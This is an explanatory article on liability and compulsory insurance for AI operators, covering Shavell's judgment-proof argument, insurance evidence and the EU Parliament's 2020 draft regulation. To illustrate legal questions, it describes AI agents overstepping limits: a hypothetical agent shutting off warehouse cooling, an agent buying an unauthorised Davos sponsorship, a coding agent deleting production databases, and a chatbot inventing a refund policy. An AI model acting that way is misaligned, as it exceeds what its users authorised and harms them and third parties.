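# Compulsory Insurance and Financial Responsibility for AI Operators

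## Liability, insurance and proof of ability to pay

Financial responsibility laws require a person or firm to prove, before starting a risky activity, that it can pay for the harm the activity may do to other people. Many countries require this of motorists, shipowners and nuclear plant operators, usually by making them hold insurance. Since 2020, legislators and researchers have proposed similar duties for those who build or run artificial intelligence. Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that take instructions in ordinary language, form plans and act with little or no human oversight. An agent can place orders, move money or change software, so a firm with few assets can now do a great deal of damage.

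In a hypothetical case, a small company manages refrigeration for warehouses that store food and medicine. It runs an AI agent on a model rented from a large developer and tells the agent to reduce the electricity bills. Over a holiday weekend, the agent shuts off the cooling at eleven warehouses, and goods worth $50 million spoil. The goods belong to manufacturers and wholesalers who have never dealt with the company. The company has $2 million in assets.

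### Who owes the money

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In most accident law it depends on fault, so the owners of the goods would have to show that the company was careless, perhaps because it let the agent stop a compressor without asking a person, or because it had no temperature alarm. The company might reply that it had tested the agent for a year and that no sensible firm would have foreseen the shutdown. If the court agrees, the owners bear the $50 million loss themselves.

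Under strict liability, the owners need to prove only that the company's activity caused the spoilage, however careful the company was. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives commercial nuclear power and the storage of ultra-hazardous chemicals as activities that already carry liability without fault, and predicts that such a rule would remove all legal ambiguity for AI catastrophes. That prediction is too strong, because the parties could still dispute whether the agent caused the loss, and the rule would still have to specify who is liable.

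With AI there are several candidates: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who offers or uses a system built on it; and the operator, who controls the running system and benefits from it. In the refrigeration case the small company is both deployer and operator, but if it had sold the agent to the warehouses and left them to run it, the warehouses would be the operators. Usage varies. Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including importers and distributors, and "provider" for the developer.

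An AI agent can owe nothing, so the duty has to move to a person or a firm (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In 2022, an Air Canada customer relied on a refund policy that the airline's chatbot had made up. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the decision as authority for the deployer's responsibility. A later California statute, AB 316, similarly stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy alone as a defence (Yao, *Acting with AI*, 2026).

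How developers and deployers should divide liability remains unsettled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another 2024 case that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. Under that theory, the supplier of the technology could be liable as well as its customer. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the United States has few precedents for harm by rogue AI agents, and that liability is hard to assign partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

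Yao proposes that courts decide such disputes by using the log of the agent's instructions and actions to find where it went beyond the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to look for a way in, but not to buy one. In the refrigeration case, the log might show that the company had allowed the agent to stop compressors, which would count against the company. Or it might show that the agent acted without being instructed to and without asking for confirmation, which under Yao's scheme would point to strict product liability for the developer. This is a scholar's proposal, and it depends on records that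 a failing firm may not have kept.

Developers use contracts to limit what their customers can recover from them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Developers make an exception for intellectual property claims. If the refrigeration company spent $150,000 on model access last year, it could recover at most $150,000. The cap does not bind the owners of the spoiled goods, who did not sign the contract and may sue the developer directly. If they prove the developer liable, they could collect from it whatever the company cannot pay in courts that apply joint and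 several liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole sum.

### What a liability insurer pays

Suppose the owners sue only the company and win a $50 million judgment, but the company has only $2 million. They recover 4% of the judgment, less whatever the lawyers and other creditors take.

Liability insurance exists for this situation. It pays third parties whom the policyholder owes compensation, and it typically pays for the policyholder's legal defence as well. By one estimate that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites, liability insurers make about 90 per cent of all payments to the victims of civil wrongs. Four terms of the contract decide how much a victim sees:

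- The premium is the price, which the policyholder pays up front, normally for a year's cover.
- The limit is the most the insurer will pay.
- The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer contributes.
- An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the cover.

If the refrigeration company has a policy with a $10 million limit and a $100,000 deductible, the deductible ordinarily counts towards the limit, so the company pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the next $9.9 million. The company also pays its remaining $1.9 million. The owners receive $11.9 million and bear the other $38.1 million themselves. They recover about six times what they would have without the policy, but less than a quarter of the damage.

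Suing separately would not help them either. Policies often carry a limit per claim as well as one for the whole year. Trout gives the example of a firm with a $5 million per-claim limit whose single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits; the insurer would still pay at most $5 million. Whether eleven warehouses going warm in one weekend count as one claim or eleven depends on the policy's wording, which insurers and policyholders fight over when enough money is at stake. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

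An exclusion could reduce the insurer's payment to zero. Spoiled stock is property damage, which a business would normally expect its general liability policy to cover. Most such policies don't mention AI, and Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But in January 2026 a standard endorsement took effect that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. CSIS quotes wording filed by W.R. Berkley that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the refrigeration company's policy contained that clause, its victims would again have only $2 million to share, even though the company had paid its premium.

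### Moral hazard

Insurance also weakens the buyer's incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss. This effect is called moral hazard. Suppose a night technician, who would have noticed the temperatures rising, costs $90,000 a year. An uninsured company weighs that salary against the chance of losing its $2 million. An insured company can expect most accidents to cost it a $100,000 deductible and a higher premium at renewal, and the rest of its money is at risk only if a loss exceeds the policy limit. It therefore has less reason to employ the technician.

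The effect grows with the size of the cover, and according to Trout it is typically worse in liability insurance than in insurance on one's own life or property. A driver with generous medical cover still does not want a broken leg, but the refrigeration company's accidents hurt strangers. Insurers can reduce the effect by leaving the policyholder with part of each loss, which is one purpose of a deductible, and by charging riskier customers more. They can also inspect, make cover conditional on precautions such as human approval of any shutdown, or refuse a claim where the policyholder broke the terms. All of these measures depend on the insurer knowing what the policyholder does. CSIS regards that as the weak point with AI, because an insurer currently has no independent way to check which models a customer runs or how well it supervises them.

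An uninsured company with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it already has little reason to guard against a $50 million accident. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and much of the case for compulsory insurance starts from this problem.

### Proof in advance

Financial responsibility is a legal duty to prove in advance that one can pay for harm one may cause. The American rules for motor carriers, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, define it as financial reserves large enough to meet the liability amounts the rules set, and give insurance policies and surety bonds as examples. Under this definition the money must be available, and a policy is one way to show that it is. A California statute on oil spills, which FindLaw reproduces, also accepts a letter of credit or proof that a firm is financially strong enough to insure itself. Even a Missouri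 motorist may offer a bond or a deposit of cash or securities instead of a policy, according to the Missouri Department of Revenue's *Proof of Financial Responsibility*.

Compulsory insurance is the narrower duty, because only an insurance policy satisfies it. The two are easily confused because motorists nearly always meet financial responsibility rules by buying insurance, and IRMI's online dictionary of insurance terms lists "compulsory liability laws" as a synonym for *financial responsibility*. The difference matters for AI because a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars could satisfy a financial responsibility rule by showing its accounts, while the refrigeration company would have to find an insurer or someone else willing to guarantee payment.

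A duty of this kind does not change who is liable or for how much. If a statute had required the refrigeration company to show $10 million of cover before it switched the agent on, the company would still have owed the full $50 million judgment. A duty to insure also has nothing to cover unless someone is liable. If the owners of the goods had failed to prove carelessness under a fault rule, an insurer with a $50 million policy would have owed them nothing. Trout makes the general point that the scope of liability for an activity determines how much insurers can do about it. Deliberate harm is another gap, because a person who sets an agent to wreck a warehouse is certainly liable but cannot buy insurance against the consequences.

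Proof of ability to pay is also different from safety certification, which decides who may operate, though people confuse the two. An inspector might have certified the refrigeration agent after a month of tests, but the certificate would not have provided any money to compensate people it harmed. A reckless company with a rich parent company could still pass a financial test. In practice the two requirements are connected, because an insurer may ask for a certificate before it sells a policy. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers even founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to set standards for electrical equipment.

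First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own loss. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) discusses an incident in April 2026 in which an AI coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software firm. The firm's cost of restoring its own data is a first-party loss. A claim by a customer who suffered from the outage would fall under liability insurance. Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance concern only harm to others, on the reasoning that a firm can decide for itself how well to protect its own property. Victims may have first-party cover too. If the owners of the spoiled medicine had insured their stock, their insurers would pay them and then take over the claim against the refrigeration company, which would owe the insurers instead of the owners.

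A compensation fund pays victims directly, usually with money from a levy on an industry. It can pay when nobody is liable or when nobody can find the liable party, which no liability policy can do.

### Where the duty comes from

Legislatures can require everyone who engages in an activity to have liability insurance. In 1927, Massachusetts became the first American state to require it for motorists, and CSIS reports that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

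A regulator can also make insurance a condition of a licence. Under the Virginia DMV's *Insurance and Surety Bond Requirements*, most commercial carriers must keep proof of insurance on file, with coverage of at least $750,000 for bulk property carriers. The state may revoke the certificate or permit of a carrier that does not. It can do so without an accident or a lawsuit, but this sanction requires a licence that the regulator can withdraw, and most AI systems today run without one.

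The third route is contract. Banks often require insurance before they lend, and business customers routinely reject suppliers who cannot show that they have it. AI developers already face such requirements. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. Contractual requirements can be as strict as any statute, but the parties write them to protect themselves and can waive them. The warehouses could have required the refrigeration company to carry $50 million of cover, but the owners of the goods had no contract with it and so could not.

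A legislature that wants its own insurance or financial responsibility requirement has to decide who must meet it, which harms it covers, how much cover to require, and what forms of proof to accept and from whom. It also has to decide who pays victims when the cover runs out or there was none, and whether the underlying liability should depend on fault.

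## Why the law might require insurance

The main economic argument for compulsory insurance concerns firms like the refrigeration company, which could destroy $50 million of other people's goods while owning only $2 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the argument its standard form. It has five steps:

1. A firm with assets *A* can cause a loss *L* that is larger than *A*.
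2. A court can take no more than *A* from the firm, so the firm treats an accident that costs other people *L* as one that costs *A*.
3. The firm therefore spends too little on precautions, and it takes up some activities whose risks outweigh their benefits.
4. The firm will not choose to buy enough insurance to correct this, because much of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave with the victims.
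5. If the law makes the firm buy cover, the premium charges it in advance for harm that it could not pay for afterwards.

Shavell calls a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, so a company with billions of dollars can be judgment-proof if it is able to cause more harm than it can pay for.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets, is strictly liable for the harm it causes, and runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders. The developer could halve the risk for $200 million a year, perhaps by testing its models for longer before release. This would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), far more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million a year to its owners (0.5% of $10 billion).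 They would be $150 million a year worse off if they paid for it, so they leave the risk at 1%.

Let *p(x)* be the chance of an accident when a firm spends *x* on care, and let *L* be the damage an accident causes. Society's costs are *x + p(x)L*, and they are lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected damage. A firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* can lose only *A*, so it minimises *x + p(x)A* instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and the poorer it is, the less it spends.

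A fault rule reduces the problem. A careful developer owes nothing under this rule, so taking the precaution eliminates its whole expected penalty (1% of its assets) instead of half. A developer would then pay for the precaution if it had more than $20 billion in assets, compared with more than $40 billion under strict liability. A developer with $10 billion would not take the precaution under either rule.

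The developer may also run a system that it ought to shut down. At a 1% risk, the system causes $1 billion in expected damage a year, of which the developer can expect to pay $100 million. If the system earns $400 million a year, the developer will keep running it, even though outsiders lose more than the developer gains.

Full insurance at a fair price would cost the developer $1 billion a year. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover damage that the developer could not pay for itself, so it has little reason to buy the policy. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof firm that is indifferent to risk buys no cover. A firm that dislikes risk buys it under strict liability only if its assets exceed a critical level. Because judgment-proof firms may not buy insurance voluntarily, the argument supports requiring it, not just improving the insurance market.

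Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including one of oil and gas wells, as strong support. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, likewise concluded that fines give small owners of underground fuel tanks too little incentive, because owners can escape them through bankruptcy.

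### What compulsory cover changes

Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $50 billion of cover. A fair premium is $500 million a year if the risk is 1%, and $250 million if it is 0.5%. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges accordingly, the developer saves $250 million in premiums, on top of the $50 million that the precaution was already worth to it. That $300 million exceeds the precaution's $200 million cost, so the developer takes it.

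If the insurer cannot check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. The precaution is then still worth only $50 million to the developer, so the developer does not take it.

| Cover | Value of the precaution to the developer | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| $50 billion, premium reflects care | $300 million | Yes |
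| $50 billion, flat premium | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion, premium reflects care | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion, flat premium | Nothing | No |

The last row shows the worst outcome. A developer with full cover at a flat premium loses nothing in an accident, so it has no financial reason to prevent one. Without insurance, it would at least have paid $40 million for a precaution that halved the risk. Shavell proved the general result that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot.

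With $50 billion of cover, the moral hazard is slight because an accident would still take all the developer's assets. Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that some moral hazard remains. After paying a $500 million premium, the developer has only $9.5 billion left to lose, so the precaution is worth $47.5 million to it instead of $50 million.

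A flat premium can still drive firms out of a business that is too dangerous for what it earns, although it cannot make the remaining firms more careful. The system that earned $400 million a year is no longer worth running once the developer has to pay $500 million to insure it. To set such a premium, an insurer needs to know the average risk of the activity, but not how careful each firm is.

A legislature could instead require the developer to own $50 billion. Shavell compared such asset requirements with compulsory insurance and found that asset requirements keep out firms that ought to operate. His earlier paper gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate may not own $2 million, but it could operate if it were allowed to buy insurance instead. In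 Shavell's model, if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. If they cannot, either may be better, since an asset requirement does not weaken the incentive to take care for firms that meet it.

Shavell's argument is also weaker for harm to a firm's own customers. Customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product, which gives the firm a reason to reduce the risk even without a legal duty to do so. For AI, this favours requiring insurance only for harm to outsiders, although customers may not understand an AI system's risks well enough to demand a discount.

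Insurance is only one of several possible remedies. Shavell also considered safety regulation, criminal penalties, making parent companies liable, and even banning liability insurance. The Soviet Union had adopted such a ban, apparently for fear that insured people would take less care. Shavell thought all of the remedies imperfect. For example, a safety regulator can order the developer to take the $200 million precaution, but the regulator has to know which precaution to order, and a developer that complies still does not pay for the risk that remains.

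### Evidence from fuel tanks and roads

A policy change in Michigan came close to a test of how flat premiums and risk-based premiums differ in their effects. Federal rules issued in 1988 required the owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, which was priced by risk. One large insurer's base premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones.

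*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. In Michigan, the yearly rate fell from 6.51 leaks per 100 sites before the change to 2.56 after it. In Illinois, which kept its fund, the rate fell from 5.23 to 2.82, as owners there also replaced or removed old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference amounts to more than 3,000 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

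About half of the extra reduction relative to Illinois came from sites that stayed open, and the rest came from sites that closed. The sites Michigan lost had leaked more, though it did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. Premiums are a plausible reason. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 on the first year's premium, while doing the work a year early cost roughly $2,700.

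This is good evidence that premiums which reflect risk can reduce accidents, but it comes from a single state. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve, and Yin and colleagues wanted the study repeated in the nine states that later closed their funds. Every owner in the study had cover throughout, so it compares cover priced by risk with cover that was not, and cannot show whether compulsory cover is better than none.

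That second comparison is possible for motor insurance, and the results are less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, when many states made motor insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%.

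Cohen and Dehejia then asked how this affected road deaths. They used only the changes in insurance that the new laws caused, a technique called instrumental variables. Drivers may also decide whether to insure based partly on how dangerous the roads are, which would distort a simple comparison of deaths with the number of uninsured drivers. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by 2%. They attributed this to moral hazard, meaning that people who bought a policy because the law required it then drove less carefully.

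The overall effect of the laws on deaths is much less clear. In the simplest estimate, deaths fell after a state adopted compulsory insurance, but the fall could have been chance, and other versions of the estimate showed a rise. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully and so offset some of the harm. They may be right, but the technique works by tracing changes in deaths back to the laws, so the 2% figure deserves some caution if the laws' own effect is this hard to find. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that increases in the minimum cover that states required went with higher death rates, which is in line with Cohen and Dehejia's estimate.

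Neither motor insurance nor tank insurance is a very close match for frontier AI. Motor insurers have millions of customers and cannot watch each of them drive, while an insurer with five or six AI developers as customers could inspect every one. However, a careless driver risks his own life, and a careless AI developer may not. Tank insurers could set prices by a tank's age and material and learn from many past leaks, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

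### Could a frontier developer pay?

Shavell's argument plainly applies to small deployers and operators. It applies less obviously to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because some of them are among the most valuable companies in the world.

Trout considered whether AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, which seems to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Most of their value is in algorithms and brands, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who can leave, especially in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete clauses.

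It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $20 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but it was losing billions of dollars a year and probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Trout thought it might be able to raise the money, but its investors might instead try to sell their shares, and a fire sale could bankrupt it.

Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and thought it the most likely of the smaller companies to raise more money after such a judgment, if its investors were not scared off. These valuations date from early 2025, and a company that has become more valuable since then would raise the money more easily.

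Victims cannot collect a company's market value. That value is what investors think its future profits are worth, and a catastrophe could end those profits. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company to withdraw its models. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion caused $100 billion of damage and its shares fell by 95% before it had paid anyone. The victims would be claiming $100 billion from a company worth $50 billion, and much of that value would be in software that might sell for little at auction.

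The same collapse gives the owners a strong reason to be careful. They would lose $950 billion, so halving a 1% risk of that loss is worth $4.75 billion a year to them, more than twenty times the cost of the $200 million precaution. Shavell's model leaves this out because it includes only what a court can take. A very valuable developer could therefore have good financial reasons to prevent the accident even if it couldn't pay its victims in full.

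But those reasons depend on the public tracing the accident to the developer, and they do not grow with the damage. If a $100 billion accident would ruin a company, its owners have nothing more to lose from a $1 trillion accident. A large corporate group can also run a risky system through a subsidiary with few assets, which limits what the group can lose unless courts let victims collect from the parent company.

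Trout doubts that insurers could do much about the largest developers being judgment-proof, because these developers already have such large assets. Even the developer in the worked example, with $10 billion in assets, would need more cover than Trout thinks the market can supply. If it had a $20 billion policy and a premium that reflected how much care it took, the precaution would be worth $150 million to it, which is still less than the precaution costs.

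Trout's case for a mandate aimed at catastrophes therefore rests mainly on other causes of carelessness. Developers are racing for market share. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with competitors that do not, and one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Founders also tend to be overconfident. A high share price solves none of these problems and may make the overconfidence worse.

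### Paying the victims

The other main argument for compulsory cover is that victims get paid. In the worked example, they could recover at most $10 billion of their $100 billion in losses from an uninsured developer. With a $50 billion policy, they would receive nearly $60 billion, even if the insurer did not know how careful the developer was.

Shavell suspects that legislatures impose such duties mainly to make sure victims are compensated, but he does not think this is a very good reason, because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to people. He cites a survey of the American system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out, with much of the rest going to lawyers. Victims could instead insure themselves, or the state could set up a fund. Self-purchased insurance suits the owners of spoiled stock better than it suits people hurt in a kind of accident they had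 never thought to insure against.

Compensating victims can also conflict with preventing accidents. If compulsory cover makes people careless, some victims will receive compensation for injuries they would not otherwise have suffered. Cohen and Dehejia could not say whether potential victims gained overall from having fewer uninsured drivers on the road, because policies are often too small to cover a victim's whole loss.

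Both arguments for compulsion assume that a court would hold the company liable. A working group advising California on frontier AI suggested in a draft report that encouraging insurance could help make companies bear the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold (2025) objected in their comments to the group, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance could not do this without liability. A company that does not expect to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. A state law requiring insurance would not solve the problem. If gaps in the law, a statutory safe harbour, federal preemption or weak enforcement kept victims from winning their cases, premiums would no longer reflect the risk of harm.

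In the worked example, suppose victims could establish liability only one time in five. The $50 billion policy would then cost $100 million a year instead of $500 million. The precaution would save the developer $50 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected losses, so the developer would not spend $200 million on it, even if the insurer could inspect everything the developer did.

Some American states limit the right to sue after a car accident and have each driver's own insurer pay, a system known as no-fault insurance. Earlier studies disagreed about its effect on deaths, and most of these states had introduced compulsory insurance at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia separated the effects of the two policies and found that limiting liability raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

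Weil and Arnold asked the working group to recommend clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who do not use the AI system, and incentives to buy liability insurance. They compare liability to a carbon price, which makes a polluter pay in proportion to the damage. They reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. But insurers also have to set premiums in advance, and Weil and Arnold accept that some AI risks are hard to model, which may limit what insurance can do.

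## The European Parliament's scheme of 2020 and what became of it

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) brought compulsory insurance for intelligent machines into European politics. The Parliament cannot introduce legislation, so it used this resolution to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a proposal. Its members worried that a robot that learns from experience might do something nobody could have foreseen, and that its victims might then find no one at fault.

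They suggested, among other remedies, an obligatory insurance scheme like the one for cars. Motor insurance covers drivers' mistakes, but the robot scheme would have to take account of everyone who might be responsible, from the manufacturer to the owner. One suggestion in an annex was that producers buy the cover. A fund would pay where there was no insurance, and its contributors might receive limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for property damage. The scheme covered only machines with some physical form, so it would probably have excluded a software agent like the refrigeration company's.

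On the day of the vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of the insurers' trade body Insurance Europe objected to a blanket insurance duty for robot producers, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

The most disputed idea in the resolution was that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that Maddy Delvaux, the member in charge of the text, told the Parliament there was no question of treating robots as humans. A company is also a legal person and pays its debts from its own assets, but a robot would own only what people gave it. If its fund held €100,000 and it did €1 million of damage, the victims would recover a tenth of their losses unless the law also let them sue someone else. Electronic personality could therefore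 create judgment-proof defendants, the problem compulsory insurance is supposed to address.

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the idea two years later. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group argued that autonomous systems do not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the group for ruling out electronic personality so completely.

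The group was more favourable to compulsory insurance, with conditions. It concluded that a duty to insure is more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely it is that the operator can pay victims itself, but it set no threshold for either factor. This reasoning is close to Shavell's on judgment-proof firms. The group thought the best candidates were transport, hazardous activities and industries that can cause serious injury or environmental damage.

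The group also warned against automatically requiring insurance for an activity. Some operators can pay claims from their own funds. With a new technology, insurers may have too little experience to calculate a premium, and may refuse to sell cover. A law that required proof of insurance would then keep the technology off the market. The group suggested accepting other forms of financial security or capping liability so that insurers know the most they can lose, and the Parliament chose caps a year later.

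### Which systems needed insurance

The European Parliament passed its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It was again only a request to the Commission, but this time members attached a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles.

Article 4 of the draft makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm the system causes. The operator is liable even if it was careful or the system acted autonomously, but not if the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. Article 3 defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. However, Article 4 covers only systems listed in an annex, which the Commission was to review at least every six months.

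The Parliament left the annex blank. Axel Voss, the German member who wrote the first draft and submitted it in May 2020, had named five kinds of system: unmanned aircraft, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. He was evidently thinking of machines that injure bystanders, and the refrigeration agent does not fit any of the five kinds.

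Operators of unlisted systems would have no duty to insure. They would be liable only for fault, but under Article 8 a court would presume fault. The refrigeration company would have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed available updates. Otherwise, it would be liable for the full loss under national law.

Members saw that a dangerous new system might go on sale, and operate without compulsory insurance, before the Commission had listed it. They asked the Commission to start assessing a new system's risk at the same time as its product safety. They also recommended strict liability for any unassessed system that had caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission later listed the system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first incident. An operator could hardly have bought insurance for a strict liability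 that did not exist when the accident happened. In *AI and Civil Liability*, Galbois-Lehalle (2021) noted that this recommendation was left out of the draft articles, and asked whether two incidents would count as repeated.

### Frontend and backend operators

Voss's first version placed both liability and insurance on the deployer alone. The adopted draft distinguishes frontend from backend operators. A frontend operator has some control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, which also gives it some control. In the refrigeration case, the small company would be the frontend operator, and the developer that hosts and updates the model could be the backend operator.

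The expert group had wanted strict liability to fall on whichever of the two operators had more control. Article 11 of the draft instead makes them jointly and severally liable. An operator that pays can recover part of the money from the other, in proportion to their respective control over the risk, but only after the victim has received everything due under the regulation.

Under Article 4(4), the frontend operator must have liability insurance for the operation of the particular AI system, and the backend operator must have business liability or product liability insurance for its services. Both need enough cover for the compensation the draft provides for. A developer could presumably meet its duty with one corporate policy for all its customers, while each customer would have to make sure its own system was covered.

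Operators would not have to insure twice, so the owner of a self-driving car could rely on existing compulsory motor insurance if it covered the required amounts. The final draft also accepts "voluntary corporate insurance funds", which Voss's version did not mention. The term is undefined but might have allowed a large company to count money it had set aside for claims.

The draft left unclear whether large AI developers would have had to insure. Article 3 treats a backend operator as an operator only if its liability is not covered by the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on defective products. That directive did not expressly include software. If a court decided that an AI model was a product, its developer would not be strictly liable under the draft. Yet Article 4(4) requires backend operators to insure and does not repeat the exception. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament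 proposal for a regulation on liability*, likewise found that the draft did not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility.

Wagner (2022), a law professor in Berlin who had also criticised the draft in 2021, objected to its focus on operators. The more autonomous a system is, the more its behaviour depends on the manufacturer's design and the less on the person who switches it on. If so, requiring frontend operators to insure makes people who can do little to reduce the risk pay much of the premium. The objection is strong for a passenger in a driverless car but weaker for the refrigeration company, which decided to let the agent stop compressors without human approval.

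The draft also has very few provisions for enforcing the insurance duty. It names no authority to check policies and sets no penalty for operating without insurance. It does not let victims claim directly from the insurer, although the expert group had thought this advisable for risks similar to road traffic. Victims would have 30 years to sue over an injury, but Article 4(4) does not specify whether an operator must keep its cover in force for claims made decades later.

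### The ceilings and the pro-rata rule

Article 5 caps what a strictly liable operator owes at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. The same amounts determine how much insurance the operator needs. In May, Voss had proposed €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property, and had excluded immaterial harm.

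If several victims of one accident together claim more than the ceiling, Article 5(2) reduces all their payments in the same proportion. Suppose a street-cleaning robot injures ten people in a single operation, and each claims €500,000. The claims total €5 million, but the ceiling is €2 million, so each person receives €200,000, or 40% of the claim. Under Voss's ceiling, all ten would have received the full €500,000.

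Recital 16, one of the introductory paragraphs explaining the draft's purpose, suggests a different result. It justifies the low ceiling by stating that the regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation. If each victim has a separate ceiling of €2 million, the ten people receive €500,000 each and the operator owes €5 million.

The conflict arose when the Parliament amended Voss's version. Voss had set a "maximum total amount" for injuries to "one or several persons", and Article 5(2) shared out that total. The Parliament rewrote the ceiling and the recital to refer to one affected person but left Article 5(2) unchanged, so that paragraph still mentions "maximum total amounts", which Article 5(1) no longer contains.

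| Injury claims from one accident | Voss's draft | Final text, following Article 5(2) | Final text, following recital 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, €6 million | €6 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| 10 people, €500,000 each | €500,000 each | €200,000 each | €500,000 each |
| 100 people, €500,000 each | €100,000 each | €20,000 each | €500,000 each |

A court would probably have followed Article 5(2), because recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. A separate ceiling for each person would also have made the pro-rata rule unnecessary. Still, the rewording suggests that some members wanted a ceiling per person. A smaller problem is that Article 6 ties the compensation of injured survivors to the property ceiling, apparently by mistake.

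Under Article 5(2), an accident that injures people and damages property costs an insurer at most €3 million. Under the recital, the maximum grows with the number of victims, so an accident that injured 1,000 people could cost up to €2 billion.

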